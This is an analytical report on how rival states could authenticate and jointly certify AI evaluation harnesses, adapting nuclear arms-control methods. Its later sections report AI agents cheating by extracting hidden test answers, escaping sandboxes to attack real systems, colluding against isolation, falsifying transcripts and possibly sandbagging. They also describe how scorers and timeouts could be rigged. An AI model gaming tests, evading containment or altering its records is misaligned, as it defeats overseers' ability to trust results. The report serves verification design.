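# Authenticating and jointly certifying the software used to test AI models under an international agreement

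## What the tools are, and what each side needs to know about them

AI developers, and the government institutes that check their work, measure what a model can do by running software that gives it tasks and marks the results. Suppose two rival states agree not to deploy any model whose skill at some dangerous activity, such as breaking into computer networks, exceeds a set level. Each will want to see tests of the other's models, and somebody has to supply the testing software. The state whose model is being tested has reason to worry that the software will be used to steal its secrets, and the other state has reason to worry that the results will be false.

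This problem arose earlier in nuclear arms control. An inspector checking a declaration about a warhead needs an instrument that measures the warhead, but the owner cannot let the instrument reveal the design. American nuclear weapons laboratories have written about such instruments for more than two decades, and much of the vocabulary for judging AI testing tools comes from their work. For AI, joint approval of testing tools is still a proposal. No publicly known agreement obliges rival states to test each other's models, and no two rival governments are known to have approved a tool for doing so.

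### The parts of an evaluation stack

An evaluation stack is everything involved in producing a test result, from the questions to the chips. For example, a task might ask a model to break into a deliberately weak web server and find a secret phrase stored there. The task set is the collection of such tasks, each with its instructions, its materials (here, a copy of the server) and usually the right answer. The evaluation harness is the program that runs the test. It sends the instructions to the model, acts on its replies and keeps the record. When the model replies with commands, the harness runs them in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment from which they can reach only the practice server, and returns the output to the model. This may repeat dozens of times. At the end, the scorer, the part of the harness that decides whether the model passed, compares the phrase the model found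 with the right one. Some scorers are a single line of code, but for a task such as writing a research plan, the scorer may have to be an AI model too.

The model under test is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that does nothing by itself. An inference engine loads the weights into memory and computes the model's reply from them, a fragment of a word at a time. Drivers translate the engine's requests into instructions for a particular make of chip. The hardware, mostly accelerator chips with their memory and the network links between them, does the arithmetic.

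A fixed script does not suit every test, so some evaluations add a testing agent, an AI model with instructions and tools that conducts part of the evaluation. It might reword a question that the model has refused, or continue a half-finished attack. The agent has its own weights and instructions, which add a good deal to what the two sides must inspect. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a report from the US non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest an ambitious version, an "evaluations bot" that rival states would build together and trust to run repeated experiments on a model, and even retrain it, with direct access to the weights. They leave open whether anyone can make such a system competent and trustworthy enough.

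### Host, monitor and their two fears

The nuclear literature calls the two sides the host and the monitor. The host is the state whose AI model is being tested, usually on its own territory and hardware. The monitor is the state or international inspectorate that relies on the result. Brotz points out in *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems* that in a treaty between two powers, each plays both roles in turn. In a treaty with many members, a state may be a monitor without ever being a host. Playing both roles restrains what a state asks for, because it will have to grant as host any access it demands as monitor.

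*Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) divides what the host wants to protect into direct information about the item and "corollary" information about the facility and its procedures. For an AI model, the direct secret is the weights, because anyone who obtains them has the model. The corollary secrets might include the methods used to speed up the inference engine, the layout of the data centre and whatever else runs on the same machines.

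The monitor fears a false result, but it also has information to keep secret. Scher and Thiergart count the evaluation prompts among the things that need protection. A host that knew the tasks in advance could train its model on them, or train it to fail them.

MacArthur and colleagues call it "relatively straightforward" to satisfy one party about the equipment but much harder to satisfy both, because each wants to be the last to handle it. After checking a tool, each side will want to keep the other's engineers away from it. Buying the tool from a third party does not solve this problem. Under Brotz's rule, equipment belongs, for purposes of trust, to whichever party last had sole control of it. So if the host's staff download and install an open-source harness the day before an inspection, it counts as host-supplied, even if its original source is reputable.

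The two sides therefore put different questions to each part of the stack.

| Part | What the host needs to know | What the monitor needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Task set | No task draws out secrets beyond the agreed question | The host has not prepared the model for these tasks |
| Harness | It records the agreed data and nothing more | It puts every task to the model and keeps every answer |
| Sandbox | It offers no way out to other machines | Nobody outside can help or hinder the model |
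| Testing agent | It cannot pass on what it learns about the model | It presses the model as hard as the parties agreed |
| Scorer | The score reveals only the agreed result | It marks passes and failures correctly |
| Inference engine | The monitor's software cannot read the weights through it | It runs the declared model at full strength |
| Drivers and hardware | They contain no hidden storage or transmitter | They carry out the computation as requested |

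### Authentication and two kinds of certification

In arms control, authentication is the process by which the monitor "gains appropriate confidence" that what a monitoring system reports "accurately reflects the true state of the monitored item". A joint task force of the US Departments of Energy and Defense gave this definition in June 2001, in guidelines that MacArthur and colleagues quote. In everyday computing, the word means proving who is logging in.

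The definition is broader than it may seem, because the monitored item here is an AI model and its true state is what the model can really do. A genuine, unaltered harness would fail the definition if it tested the wrong model, or if the right model held back during the test. Brotz distinguishes whether a piece of equipment gives correct data, which is a question about the equipment, from whether the measurements are complete enough to judge compliance, which is a question about the whole inspection system that no work on the tool can answer. In the narrower sense that matters for software, authentication is the process by which the monitor gains confidence that a tool and its output are genuine and unaltered.

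Certification has two meanings. In warhead verification, *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers* (Tolk, 2007) describes it as the procedures by which the host, who owns the measured item, makes sure that the equipment "does not reveal sensitive information". The host's safety officers, guards and information-security staff all have a say, and the monitor need not accept or even see their reasoning. "Host certification" is a clearer name for this process. Elsewhere, certification means formal approval by a recognised body, as when the US Election Assistance Commission certifies a model of voting machine after a laboratory has tested it. This approval is public, and people who did not do the testing are supposed to rely on it.

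Joint certification, the subject of most proposals for a shared testing tool, belongs to the second family. It would be a formal statement, accepted by all parties, that one exact version of a tool meets agreed requirements. It could not replace the private checks, because each side would be unlikely to sign until it had satisfied itself about its own concern, which is leaks for the host and false results for the monitor. The certificate would record that both had done so.

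The two private checks require different levels of assurance. MacArthur and colleagues write that the host needs "total confidence" and the monitor only "appropriate" confidence. They call this a seeming asymmetry, since either party can veto the design. The stakes still give it some basis, at least for AI, because a host cannot undo a leak of its weights, while a monitor that doubts one result may be able to ask for another test.

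The checks differ, but they all require that the tool do what the parties agreed and nothing else. Brotz proposes listing the agreed functions so completely that any function not on the list counts as forbidden. It is much harder to check that the tool does nothing else than to check that it does what was agreed. Good behavior in a test proves little, because the tool may contain what Tolk calls a "hidden switch", a feature that makes equipment work properly during testing and give altered results in real use. Brotz notes that physically inspecting programmable equipment doesn't help either, so the parties have to examine the software.

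### Hashes and digital signatures

Once the parties have examined a program, they need a way to recognise it again. A hash is a short fingerprint that a standard calculation produces from a file. The widely used SHA-256 method produces a hash of 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters, whatever the size of the file. Changing one bit of the file produces an entirely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same SHA-256 hash. Two delegations can therefore confirm that they hold identical copies of a program by reading 64 characters to each other over the telephone. A digital signature shows who signed the hash. The signer has two mathematically linked keys, one private and one published, and uses the private key to turn the hash into a signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches that exact file and that only the holder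 of the private key could have made it. If host and monitor both sign the hash of version 3.2 of a harness, neither can later claim to have approved something else.

A hash can show that two copies of a program are identical, but not that the program works properly or is free of malicious code. Brotz therefore distinguishes exact comparison from functional comparison. Exact comparison checks a program, bit by bit or by its hash, against a copy that the parties already trust, and it leaves very little doubt. Functional comparison checks whether software meets its specification. It usually leaves some doubt, and in many cases the tools for it are still being researched or do not exist. The parties nevertheless need functional comparison first, because it gives them the trusted copy that exact comparison requires.

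Signatures also depend on who holds the private key, and a key hidden inside the equipment is another thing the other side cannot inspect. MacArthur and colleagues list "no secret keys" among the design rules for both parties.

### Where things stand in December 2026

The United States and China have started to talk about AI risk but have not committed to anything that would require a shared testing tool. In September 2026 they held what China's commerce ministry described as their first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026). At the summit in Washington later that month, they agreed to continue the talks and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House called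 the continued talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after President Trump's preferred name for AI, and said they would take place by November.

Testing has since come up, in a modest form. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a preview of the November talks from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, listed the grading of risks, the reporting of incidents and the place of AI in wider exchanges between the two countries, but not mutual testing. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went a little further in November, saying he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", though this is much less than testing each other's models. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reported his remark and also quoted Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who thought an arms control treaty for AI "very, very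 unlikely for the foreseeable future".

Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. By Bessent's account, they agreed that no major military operation should go ahead without human involvement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* observed that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* noted that the Chinese foreign ministry, in its account, mentioned keeping AI under human control but named no limits on military systems. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the two governments had set the next round of the AI dialogue for 27 November. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article by Gilad Abiri, proposed that the two sides next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Nothing the two governments announced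 in September or at Shenzhen obliges either to open a model to the other's tests.

Researchers have gone further than diplomats, though mostly in theory. Scher and Thiergart describe an evaluation in which "mutually verified evaluation code" runs inside a protected part of a processor, so that neither side can see the other's secrets. The hardware would also hash the model's weights and code and sign the result, and an inspector could compare that hash with one from the deployed model. They regard the scheme as mostly solved in principle but doubt that existing chips would withstand attack by a determined state. If the flaws in those chips cannot be fixed, they expect that even these basic guarantees could take several years. In their chapter on evaluations, they write mainly about the hardware and the identity of the model. They write much less about how two governments would agree on the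 code, though they warn that tests with more freedom of action would make it complicated to specify "what code is approved".

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND that had not gone through formal peer review, treat verifying evaluation results as one part of a larger scheme. One rule they consider would require tests of how far a new model widens access to weapons of mass destruction before its developer may deploy it on a large scale. They think states could eventually check such rules with confidence, but expect that other states could probably evade the technical methods until research has advanced substantially. They list testing for code and data designed to deceive the verifier as an unsolved problem. They also set aside whether a score below the agreed limit means that the danger is acceptable,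 which no certificate for a tool can settle.

### An invented example

In a hypothetical case, a host has a model with one trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. Each parameter takes up one byte (8 bits), so the model fills one terabyte. Under the host's agreement with the monitor, the model must attempt 400 computer intrusion tasks, run on the host's machines, and may solve at most 20% of them. The host is therefore in breach if the model solves more than 80.

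The agreed result is a whole number between 0 and 400, which fits in nine bits, while the model's weights take up eight trillion bits. The host wants to be certain that none of the weights leave the building with the result. The monitor has to worry about small scoring errors. If the model really solves 90 tasks, a scorer that wrongly marks ten of them as failures is enough to make it appear compliant.

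## How an evaluation tool can distort a result or leak information

A harness can report 90 solved tasks as 80 because of its scorer, instructions, time limits or handling of errors, and several of these can also leak secrets from the site. A threat model is a list of what might go wrong with a system and who would benefit. The table gives one for the test in the invented example. A token is a word fragment that a model reads or writes, and a transcript is the full record of one attempt at a task.

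| Component | Possible distortion | Possible leak | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Vague instructions lower the score, and hints raise it | A question draws out facts about the host's systems, or the host copies the tasks | The monitor from the answers, the host from the tasks |
| Token and time limits | A tight limit turns successes into failures | Running times hint at the model's size and the efficiency of the host's software | The host from a low score, the monitor from the timings |
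| Answer parsing | A right answer in an unexpected format counts as wrong | A free-text answer field carries hidden data | The host, if it trains the model to use the wrong format; the monitor from hidden data |
| Error handling | Crashed attempts count as failures or vanish from the total | Error messages name software versions, files and chips | The host, which controls the machines; the monitor from the messages |
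| Scorer | It marks passes as failures, or failures as passes | Detailed marks reveal more than the agreed number | Either state, depending on the direction of the error |
| Logs | Missing or altered entries hide a wrong score | Transcripts show the model's reasoning and the monitor's tasks | The host from gaps, the monitor from full transcripts |
| Network access | The model finds answers or help outside | Weights, tasks or results leave the site | Either state, or an outside thief |

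In answer parsing, the harness extracts the final answer from the model's reply. If the harness looks for the secret phrase alone on the last line, and the model puts it in the middle of a sentence, the harness may record a failure. Errors do the most damage when the harness doesn't report them. For example, the practice server might crash halfway through a task. Unless the harness reports the crash or repeats the task, the monitor won't know that the model had no fair chance to finish it.

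AI developers already treat transcripts as secrets. OpenAI gave investigators over a thousand unredacted transcripts for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report on a hacking incident. To protect its intellectual property, it let the report quote only thirty snippets of the models' reasoning verbatim. How many bits of information a monitor may take away is a question for the design of information barriers.

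Information can also leak from the monitor's systems. METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys in March and probed its public-facing systems in May, when they tried and failed to reach internal data. It believes they obtained nothing sensitive. Even a host that had checked every line of a harness would still depend on the monitor to keep the results safe afterwards.

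### Tampering and honest error

Reviewers cannot always tell from the code whether a fault is a mistake or an attack. If a harness stops each attempt after 30 minutes when the parties agreed on 300, somebody may have left out the zero by accident or on purpose. A competent saboteur would prefer a fault like this because it has an innocent explanation.

The direction of an error also doesn't show who introduced it. A host usually wants a low score so that it can deploy its model, and a monitor that hopes to hold back a competitor wants a high one. But a host might exaggerate its model's hacking ability to deter an enemy, and a monitor whose government has staked its reputation on the agreement might prefer not to discover a breach. If both states use the same tool on each other's models, a fault that lowers every score lets both deploy. Reviewers therefore have to look for errors in both directions,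 including errors that favor their own side.

In the invented example, suppose the model solves 88 of the 400 tasks, or 22%, which is over the 20% limit. If the harness records ten of those successes as timeouts, the count falls to 78, or 19.5%, and the host appears to comply. Eight false timeouts would have been enough, since the agreement allows 80 successes. Leaving the ten attempts out of the total, instead of counting them as failures, would also have hidden the violation, because 78 out of 390 is exactly 20%.

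If the parties set the limit in minutes, the host could cause real timeouts by running the test on slow or busy machines, without falsifying any records. A limit set in tokens would not depend on the speed of the hardware.

Repeating the test might not expose the change, because a model's replies vary from one run to the next. If every task had an independent 22% chance of success, the number of solved tasks would have a standard deviation of about eight. Real variation is usually smaller, because a model solves some tasks nearly every time and others never, but a shift of ten tasks could still be mistaken for chance. The transcripts would be better evidence, since a monitor could search the ten timed-out attempts for the secret phrase if the host let it read them.

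### How the harness shapes the score

The distortion in the invented case is 2.5 percentage points, but honest choices in the design of a harness can change a score much more. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that a player has to work out without instructions. In September 2026, its publisher tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on it with two harnesses. The model's best score was 62.7% with one and 99.9% with the other, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

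The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model writes for itself, while the Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's earlier reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed. On the Standard harness, the score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on how much the model was set to reason, but on the Provider Adapter harness it stayed above 96% at every setting.

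OpenAI had found a similar effect in its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The official harness had discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI has an interest in harnesses that raise its models' scores, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support the same conclusion.

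Neither harness is faulty. ARC Prize uses the Standard one to compare models from different companies under the same conditions, and the other to find out what a model can do with its maker's own tools. If a treaty set a limit of 70% on this benchmark without naming the harness, Astra would comply under one and breach the limit under the other. A monitor worried about danger would presumably want the higher score, but ARC Prize could only get it by passing along reasoning data that it could not read. The monitor would have to accept similarly unreadable data from the host.

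Reports of a result can also omit which harness produced it. TNW acknowledged in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness.

A few sentences in a prompt can change a test result. The AI company Anthropic placed its Claude models in deliberately weak sandboxes, with something useful left outside. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026) quotes its finding that recent models accessed, tried to access or looked at what lay outside 21–32% of the time. When the standing instructions described the sandbox and its rules, the rate fell to about 2% or less. A host that wanted its model to look obedient would ask for the test to include those instructions, and a monitor might reasonably answer that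 real users will not always supply them.

### What counts as a pass

A scorer has to apply a rule, and the parties may not have agreed on one. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In some cases, the model extracted hidden tests or answers. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated those attempts to cheat.

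| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

METR regarded none of the three as a robust measurement. It usually counts cheating as failure, which makes sense for ordinary programming tasks. That rule would be strange for the invented treaty, because a model that breaks into the testing system instead of the practice server has still shown hacking skill. The host would want to count that as a failure and the monitor as a success, so they would have to agree on how to score it before the first test.

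Protection against leaks can also give the host power over the findings. A confidentiality agreement gave OpenAI the right to review and approve METR's post about this result. METR understood that the review was only for confidential material and says it changed no conclusions, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information.

Scorers also make mistakes. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects. A model solves a problem if its code passes the project's tests. OpenAI audited 138 problems that one of its models had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious faults in 59.4% of them (about 82). One test called a function by a name that the task description never mentioned, so correct solutions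 that used another name failed.

The audit also found errors in the other direction. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce parts of some problems or their solutions, which means the models had seen them in training. OpenAI began to suspect this when its GPT-5.2 model solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible.

OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, in February and withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. Some tests are too strict, some prompts omit requirements or mislead the model, and some tests check so little that an incomplete solution passes. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark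 because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

OpenAI is not a neutral auditor, and its first audit concentrated on problems that its own model had often failed, so it was likely to find tests that were too strict. A host under a treaty would have the opposite motive and might report only the faults that raised its score. Three software engineers had independently reviewed every problem in SWE-bench Verified before its release, and the faults they missed are more worrying for joint certification. If honest experts missed this many, two delegations could miss a few that somebody had planted. Separate implementations of one benchmark can also disagree without any tampering.

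### When tests fail to contain the model

A harness has to keep the tested model inside the sandbox, and in 2026 several failed to. In July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the models had been told in their prompt that they had no internet access, but a misconfigured environment gave them access. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that ran the environment, had known, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed either.

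Anthropic considers the incidents closer to a failure of the harness than of the models, which mistook real systems for part of the exercise. This interpretation suits Anthropic, which made the models, and it fits some incidents better than others. In one, the model continued after recognising that its target was real.

The first review also missed a fourth incident, which Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added. It happened in January, and the evidence was in the logs for seven months before the company found it in August while collecting transcripts for METR. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

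All four incidents occurred in Irregular's environments. OpenAI disclosed a similar incident, and SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports that Irregular traced the incidents its customers disclosed to a single fault in one test scenario. A jointly certified tool would carry the same risk, because any fault in it would affect both states using it.

Government testers have also had trouble. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) describes a July test by the UK government's AI Security Institute in which an Anthropic model tried and failed to attack a real software project unrelated to the test. If this happened during a monitor's test on the host's territory, it would be a diplomatic incident as well as a technical fault.

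The incident METR investigated at OpenAI in August was more serious because the models worked against the test itself. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on computer intrusion tasks and intended to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to communicate, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Many of the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had received tasks that were impossible by mistake, so faulty tasks probably contributed to the containment failure.

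METR also found that some agents had falsified small passages in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The figure is approximate because the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

### The tested model as a third adversary

The tested model is therefore a third possible adversary of the tool, besides the host and the monitor, and it may serve neither state's interests. A model that passes by cheating can put an honest host in breach. A model might also underperform on purpose. Scher and Thiergart list deliberate underperformance, by developers or by models themselves, among the unsolved problems of evaluation. A monitor that saw an unexpectedly low score could not easily tell whether the developer or the model had caused it.

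This weakens the remedy in the invented case, where the monitor searched the timed-out attempts for the secret phrase. The search works only if the model could not alter its own transcripts, so the harness needs to keep its records and scorer where the model cannot reach them. Two delegations that examined the code only for each other's tampering could easily overlook this requirement. They would also have to attack the tool as a capable model might, and repeat those attacks as models improve, because a newer model may escape a sandbox that contained an earlier one.

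## Joint design and random selection of inspection instruments

After two delegations have tested a tool and found nothing wrong with it, someone has to keep it until the inspection. If the host keeps it overnight, the monitor can no longer be sure that its readings will be accurate, and if the monitor keeps it, the host has to worry that it now contains a transmitter. This is the last-possession problem, which MacArthur and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory sum up as "Who gets it last?"

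Traditionally, one side has had most of the control over an inspection instrument. In most inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the inspectors design, build and authenticate the instrument, and the state then has a chance to certify it. In some American systems for measuring warhead material, the host built and certified the instrument, and the monitor often had very little chance to authenticate it. Either approach can work when one party is driving the agreement, but two rivals that each hold a veto are unlikely to accept either one.

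The monitor can't check the instrument by taking it apart after the measurement, because by then it may hold secrets. *Defining the Questions* (Hauck, MacArthur and colleagues, 2010) assumes that components that have recorded classified information may not leave the host country or be analyzed by the monitor. A host would presumably apply the same rule to any computer that had held part of a model's weights.

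### The six steps

MacArthur and colleagues proposed a way round this in 2012. Their instrument measures a nuclear item and shows only whether an agreed property, such as the mass of plutonium, is above a threshold. An information barrier keeps everything else inside. The procedure has six steps:

1. The parties design the instrument together, cooperate as far as they can on building and testing it, and each keep an identical reference copy.
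2. The host certifies several copies.
3. The monitor picks one copy at random for the inspection and one or more to take home. Any others go into storage under both parties' seals, as spares.
4. The monitor takes its copies apart in its own laboratory, where it can run any test it likes. The simplest is to check that the hardware matches the agreed design.
5. The parties jointly test the copy chosen for the inspection, at the host's site.
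6. They use it.

The host is the last to examine the working copy in private, so its certification of that copy remains valid. The monitor is the last to examine a second copy, which should be identical. Neither knows beforehand which copy will go where, so the host can't tamper with only the working copy, except by luck.

*Random Selection as a Confidence Building Tool* (MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues, 2010) describes random selection as a way to move authentication to another time and place. The selection itself does not authenticate anything, but it lets the monitor examine a selected instrument in its own building for as long as it wants, instead of for a few supervised hours in the host's. This makes complete reverse engineering possible.

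For the joint test in step 5, the monitor would ideally have the instrument measure a sample whose contents the monitor knew and the host didn't. But the samples are kilograms of nuclear material in a building the host controls, and MacArthur and colleagues find it difficult to imagine how anyone could put one into the instrument without the host knowing which it was. They suggest instead feeding the instrument artificial signals from a pulse generator, which would test everything except the detectors.

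An evaluation harness is easier to test this way. In the invented example, the monitor could feed it 400 recorded attempts, 90 of which contain the right secret phrase, and see whether it reports 90. This would not test the model or the inference engine, much as the pulse generator does not test the detectors. It would also miss a hidden switch that activates only in a real inspection.

### Design rules

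MacArthur and colleagues give the host and the monitor nearly the same list of design rules. The instrument should be simple and modular, with as few functions as possible and documentation complete enough for an outsider to build another. Neither party may add a "black box", meaning any part or procedure that the other does not fully understand. This is also the reason for the ban on secret keys. The parties keep track of versions so both know which design they approved. They share the points of access to the instrument, such as panels that open, but not their methods of checking it.

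The remaining differences between the host and the monitor are mostly of emphasis. The host cares more that the instrument releases no secrets if it breaks down and keeps none once the power is off. The monitor cares more about seals and other ways to detect tampering, because the instrument sits in the host's building.

Some of these rules would be hard to apply to AI testing. A harness that kept nothing sensitive after shutdown would have to erase its transcripts, which the monitor might need in a dispute. A testing agent or an AI scorer would also fit poorly with the rule against black boxes, since nobody can yet fully explain what a large model's weights do, even if both parties have a copy.

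### The host's chance of success

Suppose the host presents N copies and has tampered with t of them. The monitor picks one to use and m others to tear down, all at random, and a teardown always reveals tampering. The host succeeds if the working copy is one of the t and none of the m is. The probability is

(t/N) × C(N − t, m) / C(N − 1, m)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The first factor is the chance that the monitor picks a tampered copy to use. The second is the chance that all m teardowns then fall on clean copies.

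With ten copies, two of them tampered with, and three teardowns, the first factor is 2/10. Eight of the remaining nine copies are clean, so the second factor is C(8, 3)/C(9, 3) = 56/84, or two thirds. The host's chance of success is the product, 2/15, or about 13%. No other value of t gives it a better chance.

| Copies tampered with (of 10, with 3 teardowns) | Host succeeds | Monitor finds tampering | Neither |
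|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 30.0% | 60.0% |
| 2 | 13.3% | 53.3% | 33.3% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 70.8% | 16.7% |
| 4 | 9.5% | 83.3% | 7.1% |

A host that tampered with two copies (t = 2) would be four times as likely to be exposed as to succeed. If exposure would end the agreement, the host might prefer to tamper with only one, which lowers its chance of success only slightly but its risk of exposure by almost half. The last column covers cases where the monitor uses a clean copy and finds nothing, but a tampered copy remains among the stored spares.

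The number of teardowns changes the host's best choice.

| Teardowns (of 10 copies) | Host's best number to tamper with | Host succeeds | Monitor finds tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 5 | 27.8% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 3 | 17.5% | 53.3% |
| 3 | 2 | 13.3% | 53.3% |
| 4 | 2 | 11.1% | 66.7% |
| 5 | 1 | 10.0% | 50.0% |
| 9 | 1 | 10.0% | 90.0% |

The first teardown accounts for most of the reduction in the host's chance of getting a tampered copy into use undetected. From the fifth teardown onwards, the host's best strategy is to tamper with a single copy and hope that the monitor uses it. With ten copies, this has a 10% chance of success, and further teardowns make exposure more likely without lowering that chance. To bring it below 10%, the parties need both more copies and more teardowns. With twenty copies, the host's chance is 5% if the monitor takes ten apart, but almost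 12% if it takes apart only three.

A host that needed false results at two inspections, each with a fresh set of ten copies, would have less than a 2% chance of succeeding at both, so the 13% chance at a single inspection is less worrying than it may seem.

All of these figures assume that a teardown always finds any tampering. If each teardown had only an independent 50% chance of finding it, the host would do best to tamper with five of the ten copies and would succeed about 23% of the time. But if the monitor's laboratory misses a change in one copy, it will probably miss the same change in every copy, and a host that knew this could alter all ten and succeed every time. Random selection catches copies that differ from the agreed design in ways the monitor can detect, but it can't catch a flaw in the design itself, because every copy has it.

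### Steering the choice

The calculation also assumes that the choice is random and that the monitor receives the copy it picked. Hauck and colleagues doubt both assumptions. Their paper, a research agenda based partly on a workshop at Los Alamos, draws on psychology and studies of stage magic.

People often fail to notice a change when their attention is elsewhere, so a host could swap one box for another during a fire alarm, a medical emergency or even a birthday celebration. Magicians also use "forcing", arranging a choice so that the other person picks what the magician wants. A host could do this by giving ordinary-sounding reasons, such as a lack of time or the position of the power sockets. People tend to invent reasons for their choices afterwards, so an inspector might never realise that anyone had influenced the decision.

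Forcing the monitor's choice could invalidate the calculated odds of catching tampering. If the host could get the monitor to use one particular copy half of the time, it would tamper with that copy alone and succeed half of the time, however many other copies the monitor tore down. Tearing down more copies would make exposure more likely only when the monitor used a different copy. Drawing lots would remove most of the host's influence, provided that the monitor trusted the lots. Hauck and colleagues recommend guarding against swapping by putting each copy into a tamper-indicating container as soon as the monitor has chosen it and strictly limiting how the two teams interact.

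### Custody, cost and good faith

MacArthur and colleagues warn that choosing the copies is only a small part of the work. The host has to guard the working copy between certification and the inspection. The monitor has to keep track of that copy from the moment it is selected, inside a building the monitor does not control, and protect the other copies on their way to its laboratory. They write that these precautions can be cumbersome and expensive if carried to extremes, and that the practicalities "are not well understood".

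Building the instruments from modules would reduce the cost of random selection. MacArthur and colleagues' 2010 paper describes a neutron detector made of six separate slabs, so that the monitor could take home a slab instead of a whole detector. Small modules are cheaper to duplicate and easier to transport, but inspectors may lose track of modules that are too small.

There is also little experience of joint development. MacArthur and colleagues say that a project on AVNG, a Russian instrument, demonstrated it only in part. They assume that both parties are committed to the agreement. That assumption is reasonable for the design stage, since a party that wants the agreement to fail can veto every design. It is less reasonable for the later steps, because the monitor takes copies of the instrument apart in case the host intends to cheat.

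### How START handled equipment

The six-step procedure is a proposal, but the United States and the Soviet Union did agree on detailed rules for inspection equipment in START, their 1991 treaty on strategic nuclear weapons. The U.S. Department of State's *Equipment for Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities* lists even simple items such as plumb bobs and rolls of tape. An American team inspecting a missile base could bring ten 3-metre measuring tapes, and a Soviet team could bring five 5-metre ones.

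Under the U.S. Department of State's *Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*, the host's escorts examined even listed equipment every time it entered the country, normally with the inspectors present. The escorts had to establish, to the satisfaction of both parties, that the equipment could not perform "functions unconnected with the requirements of inspections". The host could impound any item that it concluded could perform such functions, but the escort had to explain why, and the inspectors could argue. If they still disagreed, both sides recorded their views in a joint document and left the dispute to diplomats or to the treaty's commission. Meanwhile, the item stayed in a store that neither side could open alone.

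The treaty had stricter rules for the larger shipments that supplied permanent monitoring posts. The U.S. Department of State's *Procedures for Delivering and Examining Equipment and Supplies Transported by Inspection Airplanes* required an inventory ten days before the aircraft arrived. The two sides checked the cargo against it and signed a joint list of what had arrived. If they did this at the airport, both put their seals on the cargo before it travelled on. The host could also object later, while the monitors were installing or using the equipment.

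The Technical Equipment Inspection Program did the US side of this work, checking that foreign teams' equipment was consistent with the treaty, safe to operate and no serious threat to national security. It also covered the Open Skies and chemical weapons treaties. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency (2003), which ran the program, sought a contractor to help make sure at the point of entry that items were "identical" to those on each treaty's Certified Equipment List. Checking equipment against an approved list resembles checking software by its hash, except that people had to examine the objects.

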